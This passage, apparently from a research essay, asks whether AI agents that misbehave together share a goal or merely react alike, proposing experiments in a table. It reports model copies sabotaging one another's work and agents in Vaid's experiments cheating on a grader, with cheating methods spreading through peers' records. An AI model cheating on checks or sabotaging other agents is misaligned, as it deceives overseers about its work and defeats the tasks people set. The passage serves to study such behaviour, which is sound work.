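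However, agents that run on the same model can still have different goals. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon began to sabotage each other's work. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the copies agreed on a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. The copies came into conflict because they reacted in similar ways but had different tasks.

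Several experiments could tell the two readings apart.

| Change | If influence has created a shared goal | If similar agents respond alike |
|---|---|---|
| Put an agent in the same situation without the others' work | It rarely joins in | It behaves as the group does |
| Show a random half of the agents what a peer did | The behavior spreads mainly among that half | Both halves behave alike |
| Add agents that run on a different model | They adopt the behavior after contact | They behave in their own way |
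| Give everyone a new task | The agents pursue the old goal there too | The behavior stops |
| Block the usual method | The agents look for another way to the same result | They stop or return to their instructions |
| Undo one member's contribution | Others make up for the loss | Others carry on as before |

The results so far partly support both readings. Many of Vaid's agents cheated without any peer to copy, which supports the second. But the planted records show that peers' work also has a large effect, and Hu and colleagues found that such effects can cross from one model to another. The weak carryover to fresh agents suggests that agents pick up a method, or a belief about what the grader permits, far more than a lasting goal.

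The table's first three changes can reveal influence, but they cannot show that the agents share a goal. A peer's example is part of an agent's situation, and agents may copy it for their own separate benefit. In Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated could improve its own result by cheating, so none needed to care about the team's result.

The last two changes are better tests of a goal because they resemble the causal test, in which a single-agent model has to predict how a group responds to interventions. Measuring synergy would not be enough, since opponents can also score highly on it. In Vaid's setting, a researcher could let a team adopt one way of cheating and then block it, while leaving the agents able to use another forbidden method or report the fault. If the agents had only copied a method, most of them should go back to behaving as they do alone. If they wanted to pass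 by any means, they should look for the other method. To test whether they wanted the team to pass, the researcher could let an agent give up some of its own score to raise a teammate's.
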